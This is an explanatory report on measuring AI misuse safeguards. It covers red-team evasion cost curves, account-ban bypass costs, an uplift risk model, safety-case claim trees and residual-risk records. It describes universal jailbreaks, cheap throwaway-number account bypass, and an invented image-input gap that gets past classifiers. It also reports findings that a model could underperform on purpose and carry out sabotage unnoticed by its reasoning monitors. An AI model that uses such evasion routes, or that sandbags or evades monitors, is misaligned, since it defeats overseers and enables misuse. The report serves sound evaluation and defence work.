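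Testers can take the requests in any order, reword them, split them up and combine parts of several answers. A grader scores each submission from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant), and testers who score badly can try again. As in Anthropic's public demonstration, this feedback makes the task easier than a real attack, so the safeguards should look weaker than they are, which is safer than having them look stronger.

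Each tester's results form an evasion cost curve, which plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. One tester might get nothing for 40 hours, find a trick that gets answers to 5 of 30 requests by hour 60, and discover a universal jailbreak at hour 90 that gets answers to the other 25 in an afternoon. A second might get two answers in 100 hours. An attack success rate would merge all their attempts into one percentage and omit the most useful fact, that the first tester took 90 hours to find a universal jailbreak.

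The curves are reliable only if the testers are well motivated. In the paper's example, contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. None of the contractors owns shares in the company.

### The ban evaluation

Clymer and colleagues leave account bans out of the main evaluation because banned testers couldn't keep testing the classifiers. Instead, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid suspicion.

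A separate ban evaluation determines the size of the penalty. Another group of testers tries to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally use, such as buying a stolen identity. The developer only has to do this once for each set of checks.

Suppose a tester needs 30 hours to get the requests answered and triggers 12 bans along the way. The adjusted time is 90 hours if replacing an account takes five hours, but only 31 hours if it takes five minutes.

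Evidence from social media suggests that weak account checks cost little to bypass. According to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), services that defeat text-message verification typically charge less than 30 US cents per throwaway phone number. At that price, 12 new accounts cost under $4. The University of Cambridge researchers who collected the prices found much higher ones in Japan and Australia because of SIM costs and photo-ID rules. An AI company may also ask for a payment card or an identity document, so it should measure the cost of bypassing its own checks rather than rely on these figures.

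The test also has to account for patching. In the paper's example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found. A tester with a new jailbreak could get every request in the set answered before the next update, while a real attacker, who also has laboratory work to do, might use only a few answers a day. The test therefore triggers an update after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can make several variations of one and give each to a different tester to measure how long such a jailbreak stays useful.

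### Combining the curves

The developer now has one adjusted curve per tester and has to predict how many requests a much larger group of attackers would get fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues combine the curves into a distribution of the number of requests fulfilled for any amount of time spent, and extend it beyond the longest time any tester worked.

The spread of this distribution matters as much as the average. If half of all attackers got through immediately and the other half needed 16 weeks, the average would be eight weeks. A developer who entered only that average into the risk model would miss the half who had full use of the assistant from the start.

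### The uplift model

The model needs several estimates from experts on the threat. They estimate the number of attempts per year, $a$, the damage from each success, $D$, and how long attackers persist, which the model represents as a probability density $f_T(t)$. They also estimate $p(t)$, an attacker's chance of success after working for a time $t$. Expected annual harm is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

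The model averages the chance of success over all attackers, given how persistent each one is, then multiplies the result by the number of attempts and the damage from a success.

The developer calculates $R$ with three versions of $p(t)$: without the assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with the guarded one. Uplift is the third result minus the first. (The paper's formula for the case without the assistant contains the curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently a misprint.)

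Experts estimate the first two curves, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities for the second. The third comes from the red-teaming:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of requests, $Q$ is the number an attacker makes per week with an unguarded assistant, and $E(r)$ is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests. An attacker who makes 30 requests at five a week needs six weeks with an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards adds four weeks, the attacker needs ten weeks to reach the same chance of success.

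### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, 1,000 people would attempt a dangerous project that an assistant could help with. Of these, 800 give up after four weeks, 150 after 12 and 50 after 26. The safeguards take up eight weeks of each attacker's time, and the developer's threshold is one additional success per year.

| Chance of success | 800 people, 4 weeks | 150 people, 12 weeks | 50 people, 26 weeks | Expected successes | Uplift |
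|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.65 | |
| Unguarded assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 4.30 | 3.65 |
| Evasion costs 8 weeks | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| Evasion costs nothing | 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 4.30 | 3.65 |

Without the assistant, the expected number of successes is $150 \times 0.001 + 50 \times 0.01 = 0.65$. An unguarded assistant raises it to 4.3, an uplift of 3.65, which is far above the threshold.

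With the safeguards on, the first group gives up before getting any help. The second has four useful weeks left, enough for a 0.1% chance, the same as without the assistant. The third has 18 useful weeks, enough for a 2.5% chance. The expected total is 1.40 and the uplift is 0.75, so the assistant passes.

All of that remaining uplift comes from the 50 most persistent people. If there were 67 of them, uplift would be just over 1 and the assistant would fail. The verdict would stay the same even if the developer were wrong about hundreds of the people who quit after a month. The experts should therefore spend most of their time on the small group who don't quit.

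The example treats evasion as a single delay at the start, which suits a universal jailbreak. In the full model, each request adds to the delay. If every useful week required a week of evasion, the third group would have 13 useful weeks instead of 18, but the first group would get two weeks of help instead of none.

An attacker who spends 10 of 12 weeks on jailbreaks might do worse than one who never used the assistant, and the formula would then show the safeguards reducing risk below its level without the assistant. Some attackers may waste their time this way, but a cautious developer wouldn't rely on it. The developer can instead use the attacker's chance of success with the guarded assistant or without any assistant, whichever is higher.

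Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure what people could do without AI. The uplift model addresses both points in principle, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues would report uplift as a ratio. In the example, the guarded assistant multiplies expected successes by about 2.2 and the unguarded one by 6.6. Ratios are easier to compare across studies, but they can't be checked against a limit on expected harm. With the unguarded assistant, the first group's ratio is infinite because its members had no chance of success without AI, yet this group adds only 0.8 successes, fewer than either other group.

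### If someone publishes a jailbreak

The last row of the table shows the case where a working jailbreak appears online and evasion takes no effort. Uplift returns to 3.65, its value without safeguards.

A jailbreak doesn't have to reach everyone to cause a problem. If a share $x$ of each group gets it for free and the rest still need eight weeks, uplift is

$$0.75 + 2.9x$$

This passes 1 when $x$ is about 9%. A private forum could be enough.

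The risk would take time to rise, because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which attempts begin on random dates and all the safeguards fail on the same day. With their example inputs, the annualised risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so their hypothetical developer, which promises to respond within one month, would have time to act. The simulation assumes that publication doesn't prompt anyone new to try and that attackers need a long time to cause harm. If they needed only days, the developer wouldn't have that time. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem.

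### The model's assumptions

The paper lists six assumptions behind the uplift model. It says some are false but argues that a developer can make all of them conservative. The right-hand column gives one way each could lead to an underestimate.

| Assumption | How it could understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Attempts shorter than two weeks never succeed | A better assistant may shorten the whole project |
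| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | The assistant may attract people who wouldn't otherwise try |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share methods |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It may also suggest a more damaging plan |
| Safeguards don't change which requests attackers make, or their order | Attackers may switch to requests that the classifiers rarely block |
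| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Software agents could use hundreds of answers a day |

The second assumption is probably the hardest to defend. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a comparable model of lone attackers trying to start an epidemic. In one scenario, he doubled the rate at which science graduates would make an attempt, because people who know AI improves their chances may be more willing to try. He found that ability and willingness multiply each other's effect, so a model that changes only ability can greatly underestimate the risk.

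*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance that an attack succeeds, an increase in the number of attacks, and the ability to hit larger or better-defended victims. A developer can roughly correct the simpler model by raising $a$ for the scenarios with an assistant. If the guarded assistant in the worked example attracts 20% more people to each group, expected successes rise from 1.40 to 1.68, and uplift over the original 0.65 rises to 1.03, just above the threshold.

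### Expert guesses about attackers

Nobody can count would-be attackers, so the numbers in the top row of the example would come from expert judgement. Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology has no equivalent, so experts there have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

Righetti had six specialists and five people with strong forecasting records review his estimates. Their own estimates varied by a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the annual risk of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths. The group medians were close to his, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

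A randomised trial gave researchers a rare chance to check such guesses. Active Site, a nonprofit, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, and practised forecasters were closest, with 16%.

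These guesses overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it, but one trial can't establish that experts generally do so. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its low success rate is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a panel should include skilled forecasters as well as biologists.

Structured questioning can also help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step protocol designed to reduce overconfidence. Each expert gives a best guess and an interval, and a developer should carry these intervals through to the final figure. If the experts in the worked example thought there could be 100 to 10,000 attackers, uplift would range from 0.075 to 7.5, and reporting only 0.75 would hide that the experts don't know whether the assistant passes.

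### Testers standing in for novices

The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Its testers are meant to be better at evasion than novices, so that the measured times are shorter than a typical attacker's. This precaution is sensible, but a small team can still miss something that one of many attackers finds by luck.

Real novices may not find the safeguards much of an obstacle. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with access to leading models from 2025. In their written responses, 89.6% of participants with model access gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and some participants had experience evaluating or prompting models. Even so,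 a developer whose testers report spending eight weeks on evasion should check that ordinary users don't get the same help by simply asking.

The two studies also give very different impressions of how much an unguarded assistant helps. On the computer tasks, model access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial, model access produced no significant gain, although the researchers had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models. An expert who had read only the first study would probably draw a much steeper curve for $p_{\text{unguarded}}(t)$ than one who had read only the second.

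The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), also found that participants who used the models more didn't perform better. This doesn't fit easily with a model in which more answered requests mean a higher chance of success. Participants who were struggling may have asked for more help, so the finding doesn't prove that extra answers are useless. But it is a reason to treat the link between requests and success as an estimate that needs its own evidence.

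### Well-resourced attackers

The uplift model covers novices following one route to harm, and the red-teaming wasn't meant to represent funded groups. A funded group could hire skilled jailbreakers, split the work among them, and have laboratory staff ready to use the answers. In the worked example, one such group a year with a 10% chance of success without the assistant and a 40% chance with it would add 0.3 to the uplift, raising the total above the threshold to 1.05.

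Clymer and colleagues deal with this outside the model. Their safety case includes a separate claim that the assistant could push risk past the threshold only by helping novices along the chosen route. Experts have to support this claim. If they can't, the developer needs another model for the stronger attackers. It can't reuse the novice figures with a larger budget, because a group that already has expertise may need only the few answers it can't work out.

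### Beyond the hours tested

Eight weeks of full-time work is 320 hours. If no tester worked more than 100 hours, the developer has extrapolated the most important number in its estimate. Such curves are hard to extend because they tend to stay flat and then jump. For example, a trend fitted to the first five days of Anthropic's public demonstration would not have predicted any of the four winners.

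Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and recommend that testing continue for as long as the assistant is available, possibly through a bounty, with testers free to spend months searching, look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets. A developer that tests only at intervals should extrapolate more cautiously. It could, for example, assume that an attacker gets everything answered soon after the last hour tested. With 100 hours of testing, evasion would then take two and a half weeks instead of eight, and the assistant in the example would fail because the 50 most persistent people alone would add more than one success.

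That assumption may be too harsh on a good classifier. The paper also warns that very conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. But the developer can replace the assumption by paying a few testers to work for 320 hours.

### When a qualitative judgement is better

A quantitative model adds little when the red-teaming result is extreme. If an expert can break the safeguards in ten minutes with a public method, no calculation is needed to conclude that they won't deter a determined attacker. If evasion clearly takes more time than the assistant would save, experts can say so directly. Clymer and colleagues recommend the model for results between these extremes.

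The method also suits harms that require a slow project and many answers better than harms such as sexual deepfakes, which require only one answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, describes the method as one path among several. A developer might instead argue that the model is too weak to add much risk even without safeguards, or that society has become better able to withstand the harm.

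The decision is harder when the experts' ranges extend far on both sides of the threshold. The paper describes its model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and says that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That is a fair reason to build one, since doing so forces experts to state what they disagree about, but it is a weaker reason to let the output decide a release. If the answer ranges from 0.075 to 7.5, the decision depends on how much risk the developer is willing to accept, and it is more honest to write a judgement that names the disputed inputs than to report a central estimate of 0.75. Righetti likewise recommends using qualitative evidence from security specialists alongside a simple model.

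The model can be useful for comparing safeguards even when the number of attackers is unknown. In the example, a safeguard that takes eight weeks to evade removes about 79% of the uplift attackers would get without it, whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000, as long as the proportions in the three groups stay the same. A developer can therefore use the model to choose between a better classifier and stricter identity checks.

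## Recording residual risks in a safety case

An uplift estimate is only one of the claims behind a decision to release a system. If testers find a gap that the developer can't close before release, the developer has to work out which claim the gap weakens, decide whether to release anyway, and record the decision so that others can check it later. Safety engineers have kept such records for decades in industries like nuclear power, and AI developers have begun to borrow their methods.

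### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines the claims in a safety case as statements about the world. A claim such as "The assistant adds no unacceptable risk" is too broad to test, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The evidence can be a test result, an expert's opinion or a company record.

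Arguments connect broad claims to narrow ones. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar. For example, a developer that has tested a classifier on 500 typed requests might conclude that it would also block those requests when they appear in pictures. Every argument depends on an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues write out as a "side-claim". Here, the decomposition works only if the list of attacks is complete, and the substitution works only if the classifier does equally well on typed requests and pictures.

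A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Suppose testers discover that the classifier never receives words inside pictures. The 500 typed results are still correct, but they no longer support any conclusion about pictures because the side-claim is false.

### The claim tree for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* arranges its claims as a tree. In simplified wording, they are:

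- C0: The assistant doesn't raise a class of risk above the threshold $T$.
  - C1: It could do so only by helping novices along one route to harm.
  - C2: While the safeguards and policies stay in force, risk along that route stays below $T$.
    - C2.1: The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month.
    - C2.2: The evaluations give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead.
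      - C2.2.1: The main red-team evaluation is cautious.
        - C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what attackers would ask.
        - C2.2.1.3: The deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones.
        - C2.2.1.4: The testers are more skilled than novices, well motivated and at least as well equipped.
        - C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in the tests as it will in use.
      - C2.2.2: The estimated cost of account bans to attackers is cautious.
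      - C2.2.3: The uplift model gives a cautious estimate of current risk.
      - C2.2.4: It also gives an upper limit on risk if the safeguards suddenly fail.
    - C2.3: The estimated risk is below $T$.
  - C3: The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

(The paper's numbering skips C2.2.1.1.) Each claim depends on all the claims indented beneath it. If C2.2.1.3 fails, C2.2.1 loses its support, and then so do C2.2, C2 and C0. The assistant might still be safe, because other parts of the evaluation may have been cautious enough to compensate, but the developer can no longer use this argument to show that it is.

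The findings in the next table are invented.

| Unresolved finding | Claim it weakens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testers could only type, but customers can also upload pictures | C2.2.1.4 | Attackers have a route that testers lacked |
| The released app shows more text after a block than the test build did | C2.2.1.3 | The deployed safeguards are weaker than the tested ones |
| Replacing a banned account takes five minutes, not five hours | C2.2.2 | The developer overestimated the cost of a ban |
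| The last serious repair took seven weeks | C2.1 | The developer missed its one-month limit |
| A funded laboratory could use the few answers that get through | C1 | Novices are not the only concern |
| A new model refuses fewer picture requests than the old one | C3 | Part of the protection has gone |

The same gap can affect different claims depending on how the developer ran the tests. If testers could use pictures in the main evaluation, their evasion times already reflect the missing picture coverage. The gap then raises the estimated risk, possibly above the threshold in C2.3, but gives no reason to distrust the evaluation. If testers could use only text, C2.2.1.4 fails and the estimate is probably too low.

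C3 needs particular care when the model's own refusals provide most of the protection. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's written policies and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. But the developer could also weaken the refusals by releasing a more compliant model. The developer's policy of continuous testing would reveal this only if the tests included pictures.

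Small doubts about many claims can also add up. Apart from C2.3, the tree has ten claims at its lowest levels. If a reviewer were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all ten hold would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. That isn't the probability that the assistant is safe, because several claims are deliberately cautious and the doubts probably overlap. But a reviewer who finds every claim convincing may still have good reason to be unsure of the conclusion.

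For some of these claims, including C2.2.1.2, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment". That is reasonable in a worked example about an imaginary company, but in a real safety case the developer would need to state who the experts were, what they examined and where they disagreed.

### What safety engineers expect of a record

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after risk-reduction measures. The second definition covers both risks that nobody can remove and risks that a developer has decided to leave for now. The developer should record which kind each risk is, because a risk it could remove needs a deadline for removing it.

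*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains how engineers handle such risks and applies the method to frontier AI. The developer first tries to eliminate a hazard. If it can't, it tries to make the harm less likely or less severe, and it documents every action it took. A "risk owner", also called a duty holder, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. This should be a named person with the power to spend the money or stop the release, because someone without that power could sign off on the risk but couldn't act to reduce it.

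British safety regulation also affects what counts as a good reason for accepting a risk, because it requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A duty holder may stop reducing a risk once the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To justify stopping, the duty holder therefore has to describe the next available measure and its burden, for example "scanning every picture for text would halve the risk but delay each answer by three seconds". "We consider the risk low" is not an adequate reason because it leaves out both.

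Feakins and colleagues also suggest ALARP for systems with a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, where the severity would seem to be infinite. It is hard to see how ALARP helps there, because if the harm really were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate and the developer could never stop reducing the risk. ALARP needs either a finite estimate of harm or an absolute limit set separately.

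Engineers keep these records in a hazard log, a running list of hazards often linked to a system for assigning work on each one. They maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Each accepted risk therefore needs a review date, or nobody will have a reason to look at it again.

### The criticism of current AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues mainly argue in their March 2026 paper that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method behind it. In their view, AI developers currently argue that a system is safe because they found nothing seriously wrong when they tested the finished product. Aircraft engineers test too, but their confidence comes mostly from decisions made throughout the design.

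They include the misuse safety case among the works that cover development briefly or not at all, which is partly fair. Clymer and colleagues do require testing to continue after release, but their argument starts with existing safeguards. It gives nobody a reason to ask why text in images never reached a classifier, or whether removing dangerous material from the training data would have made that gap less serious. A developer has to answer such questions if it lists the measures it tried, including during design.

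The template by Goemans and colleagues includes the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The evidence given is that the developer monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if they appear, and can respond to them. Feakins and colleagues also object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. They are right, because good monitoring limits the damage from a new attack but can't establish that none is possible.

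They also warn against "paper safety", documents that confirm what a company has already decided. The term comes from the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. Ryan Greenblatt has similarly objected on Redwood Research's blog that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and he wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks throughout development. A list of residual risks is useful whichever side is right, because each entry begins with a fact that counts against the system.

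Their own example of such an entry is rather thin. A model learns some dangerous facts about weapons because nobody can remove them all from its training data. Training on human preferences reduces harmful answers but isn't perfect, so the developer adds training in reasoning about safety rules. The risk owner may then accept that the preference training has made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter users). The example includes no measurements or review date. It also doesn't state how much weapons risk remains, because the risk the owner accepts is a side effect of the preference training.

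Engineering practice also has limits as a model for misuse. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. The probability in a misuse entry can rise sharply once attackers learn about the gap that the entry describes.

### A template entry

The next table is a form for recording one residual risk, filled in with an invented example. In the example, an assistant's safeguards have a gap for image inputs, which the model's refusals partly cover. Testers in the assistant's main evaluation could only type.

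| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What got through | Requests written in photographs reach the model, but no classifier receives the words |
| Conditions | Versions, accounts, kind of input | Model 4.1, text classifier 12, image classifier 7; phone app, free accounts; clear English print, one photograph per request |
| Evidence | Counts and uncertainty | 200 harmful requests, one try each: none blocked, 184 refused, 16 answered (8%; 95% interval about 5% to 13%) |
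| Severity | How useful the answers were | Nine answers had at least half the detail of the helpful-only model's |
| Claims weakened | Place in the claim tree | C2.2.1.4 and C3 |
| Component relied on | What stopped the other attempts | The model's refusal training |
| Type of protection | Designed or incidental | Incidental to the claim that classifiers protect this channel |
| Measures tried | Including those that failed | A lower image threshold blocked 11 of the 200 but doubled false alarms on ordinary photographs, so engineers reversed it |
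| Not tested | Nearby conditions that nobody tried | Repeated tries, handwriting, other languages, several photographs, photographs with typed text |
| Decision and reason | Accept, reduce or stop, compared with the next measure | Accept for six weeks while engineers connect text-recognition software to the text classifier; switching off uploads would stop blind users having letters read to them |
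| Owner | A named person and that person's powers | Helen Marsh, head of safeguards, who can switch off uploads |
| Review date | When the acceptance ends | 23 November 2026 |
| Reopen early if | Events that someone can check | The model changes; a weekly test gets fewer than 175 refusals out of 200; anyone reports a reliable method using pictures |

The "not tested" field could change the decision. Nine usable answers in 200 tries is a rate of 4.5%. If tries were independent, an attacker who sent each request up to 20 times would get a usable answer to about six out of ten requests. The sample requirement given earlier allows no more than five out of ten, so the system would probably fail. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, so the true figure may be much lower, but in this example nobody has checked. The owner should ask for a test of repeated tries before signing,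 since it would take an afternoon.

The limit of 175 refusals also needs to be justified. If the true refusal rate stays at 92%, a weekly run of 200 requests will produce fewer than 175 refusals about 1% of the time, or roughly one false alarm every two years. If the rate falls to 80%, nearly every run will raise the alarm. A limit of 183 would cause false alarms so often that staff would soon ignore them.

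The entry's reason supports a six-week delay but not a permanent exception. The software already exists, and connecting it takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent, so a duty holder following ALARP couldn't leave the gap open indefinitely. If the work runs late, the owner has to decide again and give a new reason.

A weak entry for the same gap might read, "Image inputs: risk is low. We have mitigations in place and will continue to monitor." Almost no test result could prove this wrong, and a later reader couldn't tell whether "low" came from 200 tests or from a conversation in a meeting. "Mitigations" hides the fact that no classifier receives the words. The entry also names no owner and no event that would reopen it, so nobody has to reconsider it when a new model arrives.

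Developers also need to consider all their accepted risks together. Goemans and colleagues point out that several risks can each be acceptable while their total is not. In the earlier worked example, the threshold was one additional success a year. Eight accepted gaps that each added 0.15 successes a year would add 1.2 in total and exceed that threshold. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the total as well as the individual gaps.

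### Safeguard failures in published reports

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic explained in the February 2026 edition that the Risk Report assesses security controls and deployment safeguards as well as the models. The August edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

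That report disclosed a serious safeguard failure that didn't involve a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Webull reports that the company fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

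In the claim tree, this failure would count against C3, the claim that the safeguards stay in place. Even skilled testers can't discover an unguarded route by attacking the guarded product. The 133 million figure measures exposure rather than misuse, since most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with weapons. A full entry would describe how the company searched for misuse, because that affects how reassuring the lack of evidence is.

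Amazon reported its most worrying result in useful detail. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, with 120 biology prompts. Nova Premier refused 17%, partly deflected 18% and directly answered the other 65%, or 78 prompts. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones the model should definitely not answer. The paper gives the miss rate as 61%, which implies about 72 such prompts in all.

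Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. Amazon declared the model safe for public release. Both can be true, since an answer can be improper without enabling anyone to build a weapon. But Krishna and colleagues report only the finding and the sample size, not what the company decided about the 44 answers, and promise only that future evaluations will be more rigorous.

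OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is most specific about weaknesses in the automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The model could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed, though OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that Astra violates security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

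This also bears on C2.2.1.5, the claim that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this claim partly by arguing that language models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. OpenAI's results weaken that argument, at least for models as capable as Astra. Their other argument, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, doesn't depend on the model's ability, so the results don't affect it.

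The overview is much vaguer about jailbreaks. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust" and mentions repeated testing against old jailbreaks and new automated attacks, but the overview gives no success rates or testing hours and refers readers to the full system card for more information. It could have given one success rate and its sample size in a single line, though a summary can reasonably leave out detail.

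### What the reports leave out

A safety report is easier to judge if the developer states its limits. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excludes cases where people's deliberate wrongdoing is central, so readers interested in misuse know to look elsewhere.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the August Risk Report, points out that the report has no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber activity, although cyber incidents explain more of the changes than anything else. Anthropic assesses cyber risk elsewhere, since its *Voluntary commitments* assigns that risk to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and its system cards include cyber evaluations. But a reader has to combine several documents to work out how much cyber misuse risk Anthropic has accepted.

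Nova Premier accepts text, pictures and video, but Krishna and colleagues report no safety tests that used pictures or video. They don't list this as a limitation, so readers have to find the gap by comparing the model's description with the tests.

It is also unclear what stopped some of the attempts in the same evaluation. In one cybersecurity exercise, a content filter stopped the model before it produced working attack code. That is evidence that the filter worked, but Krishna and colleagues include the exercise in their discussion of what the model can't do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, noticed a similar problem in records from simulated research scenarios. Filters were on during those trials, so METR recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off.

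### Who accepted the risk

Anthropic provides a good example of reopening an accepted risk, because readers can see the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change. According to The Next Web, the company's August Risk Report raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the new rating, refers back to that report, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cyber evaluations.

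A decision to accept a risk can also depend on an earlier decision. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) refers to the company's "very low" alignment risk rating for Fable 5. It argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying alignment properties. This argument by substitution is sound as long as the two models are similar in the ways that matter. But if the company changes its view of Fable 5, the argument for Opus 5 needs review. A hazard log should therefore record which entries depend on each other.

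Amazon's conclusion that Nova Premier is safe rests partly on judgements that outsiders can't check. In simulations with several AI agents, reviewers flagged 56% of scenarios, compared with 33% for an earlier model. Krishna and colleagues write that none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold, but they don't say what the flagged agents did or who decided that it fell short of the threshold.

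Many companies don't publish who makes such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies on whether they provide for a senior executive responsible for risk. The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%. No other company documented a similar role. The study covers only written commitments, so a company may have a risk officer without mentioning it. But if a company doesn't publish who is responsible, outsiders can't tell whether anyone decided to accept a remaining risk.

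Developers have no common format for these records. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no ready-made method existed for frontier AI safety cases. Two years later, Feakins and colleagues found that the field still lacked the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive safety requirements. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both mention safety cases, but nobody has settled what an entry for an unresolved weakness should contain. Anyone comparing two companies' residual risks must therefore use documents that cover different dangers, use different scales and appear at different times.

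### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office.

The Code's safety and security chapter also requires a Model Report for each such model before it goes on the market, in which the company must justify why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable, identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed. These duties closely match the template's reason for acceptance and reopening events. But they apply to the model's systemic risks, so a company could meet them with one general justification without writing an entry for any particular gap.

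California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less, because a framework that commits to "appropriate" safeguards is harder to violate than an easily checked one that names an owner and a review date for every gap.

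### Public summaries and restricted annexes

A complete entry would help attackers, because the fields most useful to an outside reviewer, the conditions and the untested areas, are also the most useful for planning an attack. Anyone who read the template example before 23 November would learn that printed words in a photograph get past every classifier, and that nobody has tested repeated attempts.

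Secrecy has drawbacks too. Attackers can discover many gaps by trial and error, so withholding the details may delay them by only weeks. Meanwhile, customers can't take precautions, and other developers can't check whether they have the same problem. A company can also use security as an excuse to hide a result that is merely embarrassing.

The usual compromise is a public summary with a restricted annex. Under the EU Code, for example, the company sends its Model Report to the AI Office. It also publishes a summary if that would help people assess or reduce systemic risks, leaving out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

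For the invented gap, a developer could divide the fields like this:

| Public while the gap is open | Restricted to regulators and reviewers | Public after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| One input channel has weaker coverage than the others | The channel, and the exact conditions | The channel and a general description |
| Severity, in defined terms | The attacks and the answers | The number of tests and the success rate |
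| The owner's position and the review date | Which component provides the protection | What the developer changed |
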